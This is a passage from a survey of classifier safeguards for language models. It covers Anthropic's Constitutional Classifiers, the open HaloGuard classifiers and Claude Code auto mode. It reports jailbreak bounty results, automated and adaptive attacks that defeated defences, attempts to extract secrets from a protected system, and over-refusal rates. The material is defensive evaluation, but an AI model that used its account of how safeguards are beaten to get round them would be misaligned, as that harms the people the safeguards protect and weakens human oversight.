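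The 2025 system had one classifier for the user's input and another for Claude's output. Like Qwen3Guard's streaming version, the output classifier gave a score at each token. Each score estimated whether the complete reply would be harmful, and the application stopped the reply once a score exceeded a set threshold.

Because the application can't take back a stop, one high score matters even if later scores are low. Sharma and colleagues built this into the training. If $s_t$ is the score after token $t$, the prediction that the training program compares with the label is

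$$p_t = (1-\omega)\,s_t + \omega \max_{k \le t} s_k$$

The weight $\omega$ starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training. Suppose the tokens in a harmless reply get scores of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Early in training, the predictions match these scores. Late in training, each prediction is the highest score so far, giving 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7, so the mistake at the second token counts again at the third. Using the maximum from the beginning could make training unstable, because only the highest-scoring token would affect the parameters.

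### What attackers achieved in 2025

Anthropic first offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a prototype. About 183 people made a serious attempt to get answers to ten forbidden questions, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% range 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give, although nine reports answered more than six at that level of detail. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product.

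A later version used smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted content, and covered only chemical weapons. In an automated test, it reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations (19 in a sample of 5,000) and required 23.7% more computation. The narrow subject probably kept refusals down. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's broader rules, it wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic.

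In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week attacking a system that guarded against chemical-weapons questions. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

Attacking the demo was easier than attacking a live product in two ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would have to find out by following the answer's instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged during the demo, whereas in a live product it could investigate people who kept triggering them and fix weaknesses as they appeared.

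### The 2026 design

In the 2025 design, the output classifier checked Claude's reply without the user's request. A reply such as "yes, that's the right amount" may be harmless or dangerous depending on the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which checks the request and then reads the reply alongside it as Claude writes. This required 50% more computing power than the older design.

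They then reduced computation by having a smaller classifier screen all traffic and send about 10% of it to a larger one. The smaller classifier still accounted for about 77% of the system's computation, so they replaced it with a probe, a weighted sum of the hidden states that Claude already computes.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe for a model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate model with only 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion operations per token.

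The probe has to score a reply before it is complete, although each training label applies to the whole exchange. A harmful reply and a harmless one may begin with the same polite sentence, and ordinary training would push the score for that sentence towards 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues first average the raw scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token can't cause a flag. They then give more weight to the positions with the highest averages:

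$$\text{penalty} = \sum_t w_t\,\ell\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_k e^{\bar z_k}}$$

Here $\bar z_t$ is the average score at token $t$, $\sigma$ turns it into a probability, $y$ is the label, and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy penalty. Suppose a reply has two positions with average scores of −2 and 2, which correspond to probabilities of 12% and 88% and get weights of 0.018 and 0.982. The penalty is 0.16 if the reply is harmful, because the mistaken low score at the first position has little weight, and 2.09 if it is harmless, because the false alarm at the second has almost all the weight. With equal weights, the penalty would be 1.13 in both cases.

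In the finished system, the probe checks every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score for an escalated exchange is 55% the probe's raw score and 45% the classifier's. Combining them helps because they make different mistakes. On recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores matched the Haiku-based classifier's less closely than two separate classifiers' scores matched each other.

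Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the classifiers add about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4. The table compares the stages of development, starting with a rebuilt version of the 2025 design. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it got answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's on more than five of eight questions.

| System | Computing cost | Serious weaknesses found | Ordinary traffic refused |
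|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is the reduction in compute. Anthropic reports that the final system uses 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier. It uses about 29 times less than the rebuilt 2025 design.

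Anthropic reports that refusals fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05% of requests, but the drop is only about a third when measured from the rebuilt 2025 design, which refused 0.073%. The two intermediate systems also refused slightly less than the final one. A 0.05% refusal rate still means at most 500 false alarms per million requests, far fewer than most of the detectors in earlier sections would raise.

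The improvement in security is the least certain. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak. They found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, but that result is consistent with a true rate as high as 0.028 per thousand, which is above the 0.019 measured for the rebuilt 2025 design. The final system is probably harder to beat, but the counts are too small to show by how much.

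According to a footnote, experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with a small and a large classifier, although they needed considerable effort and automated tools. Paid testers found no attack on this version that drew nearly fully detailed answers to every question.

### An open version for many kinds of harm

Anthropic hasn't released its classifiers for others to run. In July 2026, the company Astroware AI released HaloGuard 1.0, a pair of downloadable classifiers with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters, built on the same idea. They check only the user's input. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a constitution with 46 policies, 29 on harmful subjects and 17 on ordinary ones, divided into 2,940 subcategories.

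Astroware used the constitution to generate most of its 1.26 million training examples. About 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a forbidden subject, and 17% are everyday requests. For each harmful subcategory, the developers wrote a harmless counterpart on the same topic with similar vocabulary. The violence policy, for example, has a harmless category for business talk about "crushing the competition". Such pairs should stop the classifier from relying on trigger words, as MOF's extra sentences do for injection detectors.

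The data covers 46 languages, and about 37% of the training examples are in English. For an early version, the developers translated only the harmful examples, so the classifier learned to treat unfamiliar scripts as a sign of danger. It confidently flagged a Chinese sentence about nice weather. The developers then translated the harmless counterparts too.

On seven public benchmarks, the smaller model had an average F1 of 90.9 and the larger one 92.1. The next best open classifier in the comparison, which has 7 billion parameters, averaged 87.0. The smaller model wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. The larger model's error rates are unclear, because one table gives 4.7% and 7.7% and another gives 3.5% and 9.6%.

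The developers modeled their own examples on the training portions of collections that also supply four of the seven benchmarks. Fomin's results suggest that this familiarity may have raised the scores. But HaloGuard also led on the OpenAI Moderation test set, which is not among the listed sources.

The developers argue that most of the missed "harmful" prompts were mislabelled. For instance, one benchmark counts a request for a joke about men as harmful. They reviewed 1,420 errors against their own constitution and judged the benchmark's label wrong in 77% of the misses and 3% of the false alarms. Correcting the labels reduced the smaller model's miss rate to 3.1%. Some of those labels look wrong, but the developers reviewed only cases that counted against their model. The GuardReasoner study had the same limitation.

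The weakest results are in other languages.

| Language group | Harmless prompts flagged: 0.8B | Harmless prompts flagged: 4B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 16.1% |
| European languages and Hebrew | 16.2% | 12.7% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5% | 17.6% |
| Indic languages | 68.5% | 60.7% |
| Southeast Asian languages | 62.7% | 52.6% |

A service with many Hindi or Thai speakers couldn't block automatically at those rates. *HaloGuard 1.0* attributes the problem partly to a low share of harmful training examples in the last two groups. That can't be the main reason, because the share was even lower for the European group and for Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

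HaloGuard has other limits, which its developers acknowledge. It doesn't check a model's replies, an agent's tool calls or the documents an agent retrieves, and its training data only partly covers messages that mix languages. The developers also say that its benchmark results are not evidence that an agent is safe.

### What a fixed test can show

HaloGuard's benchmark scores, like those of most detectors in this field, come from fixed sets of prompts. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) argues that these sets contain attacks that worked against some earlier model when they were published but were not designed to beat the defence under test. Attacks that adapt to the defence have defeated many published detectors and other safeguards. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites one study in which such attacks beat twelve defences more than 90% of the time and another in which they beat eight defences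 more than half the time.

A better score on a fixed test doesn't mean a classifier is harder to evade. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching*, a detector that is 10% stronger on a fixed benchmark is typically not measurably harder for an adaptive attacker to beat. Suppose one classifier catches 90% of the attacks in a test set and another catches 99%. If an attacker needs only an afternoon to find a new wording that both miss, the second is little harder for that attacker to evade.

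Fixed tests are still useful for measuring false alarms, because ordinary users don't change their messages to get blocked. They also let developers compare classifiers on identical texts and check that an update hasn't made old attacks work again. A classifier that fails a fixed test will also fail against an attacker who adapts.

The commissioned test of Claude Code's auto mode recorded no successful attacks, but it also didn't measure what someone could do by working on auto mode itself. Trajectory Labs had tuned its attacks on an older Claude model and then used them on newer ones. Rehberger got past auto mode in August 2026, as Willison reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026).

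The test also provides little evidence of how much auto mode contributes. Anthropic reports that the same attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against its latest models without auto mode or other added safeguards. At that rate, 720 attempts would produce fewer than one success on average, so zero successes were likely with or without the classifier.

An adaptive test gives the attacker feedback and time. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used a language model as the attacker, which revised its approach over hundreds of rounds. The attacker made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from nine versions of a protected system. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A check in ordinary code, which examined each reply before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attempts. Such a check is easiest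 to write when the developer knows exactly which text must stay secret, and would be much harder to write for every possible cruel message.

Since determined attackers often succeed, some testers measure how long it takes them. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, although testers at the UK AI Security Institute eventually broke every system they tried. This time is a more useful measure than a pass or fail result, but it depends on the attackers' skill and tools. Even thousands of hours of human testing can't rule out a faster automated method. In February 2026, the institute reported what it believes is the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers.

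### Defences that can change

A company running a live product can log each account's failed attempts, as David C recommends, and look for similar ones across several new accounts. The UK AI Security Institute recommends this kind of monitoring because some attacks are hard to stop by examining one interaction at a time.

Classifiers are harder to get past when the service also monitors accounts and limits repeated attempts. Paid testers of Anthropic's final 2026 system made about 114 attempts an hour, and the one serious weakness they found took 30 hours, or about 3,400 attempts at that pace. If the classifier flagged nearly all of those attempts and the service closed each account after 20 flags, an attacker would need about 170 accounts.

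Ordinary users collect flags too, but slowly when false alarms are rare. At a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, a user would send 40,000 harmless messages on average before reaching 20 flags. However, Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so a chemistry teacher could reach the limit much sooner. Claude Code has a milder limit. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking the user for approval.

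Developers can retrain a classifier on the attacks that got past it. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for safety, gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had got past auto mode and kept another set secret. Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects, and Apollo then tested it on the secret set. The improved version caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The results on the secret set show that the improvement extended beyond the examples Anthropic had seen, but Apollo hadn't adapted those attacks to the improved version.

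HaloGuard's developers describe a weekly cycle meant to provide that next round. For four days, anyone can attack an agent protected by the classifier. The developers then spend three days retraining the classifier on the successful attacks before the cycle repeats with the new version. The agent's system contains planted secrets, and an attack on them counts only if the exact text appears in the reply, so an invented password doesn't count. The developers haven't yet published results showing that the classifier improves from week to week. Participants must also write in English, so the contest won't fix the false alarms in Hindi or Thai.

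Developers can retrain a classifier against an attack only after someone notices it, so other checks have to limit the damage in the meantime. On a sample of prompts from Anthropic's first bounty programme, about 14% of attacks succeeded against Claude's own safety training. Adding an input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. Participants had been attacking a system with both classifiers, but the sample was a fixed set, so a new attack could succeed more often against the combined layers.

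Auto mode has similar layers. One scans tool results for injected instructions, and another compares the agent's proposed action with what the user wanted. Anthropic says auto mode reduces risk for most users but can't eliminate it, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.
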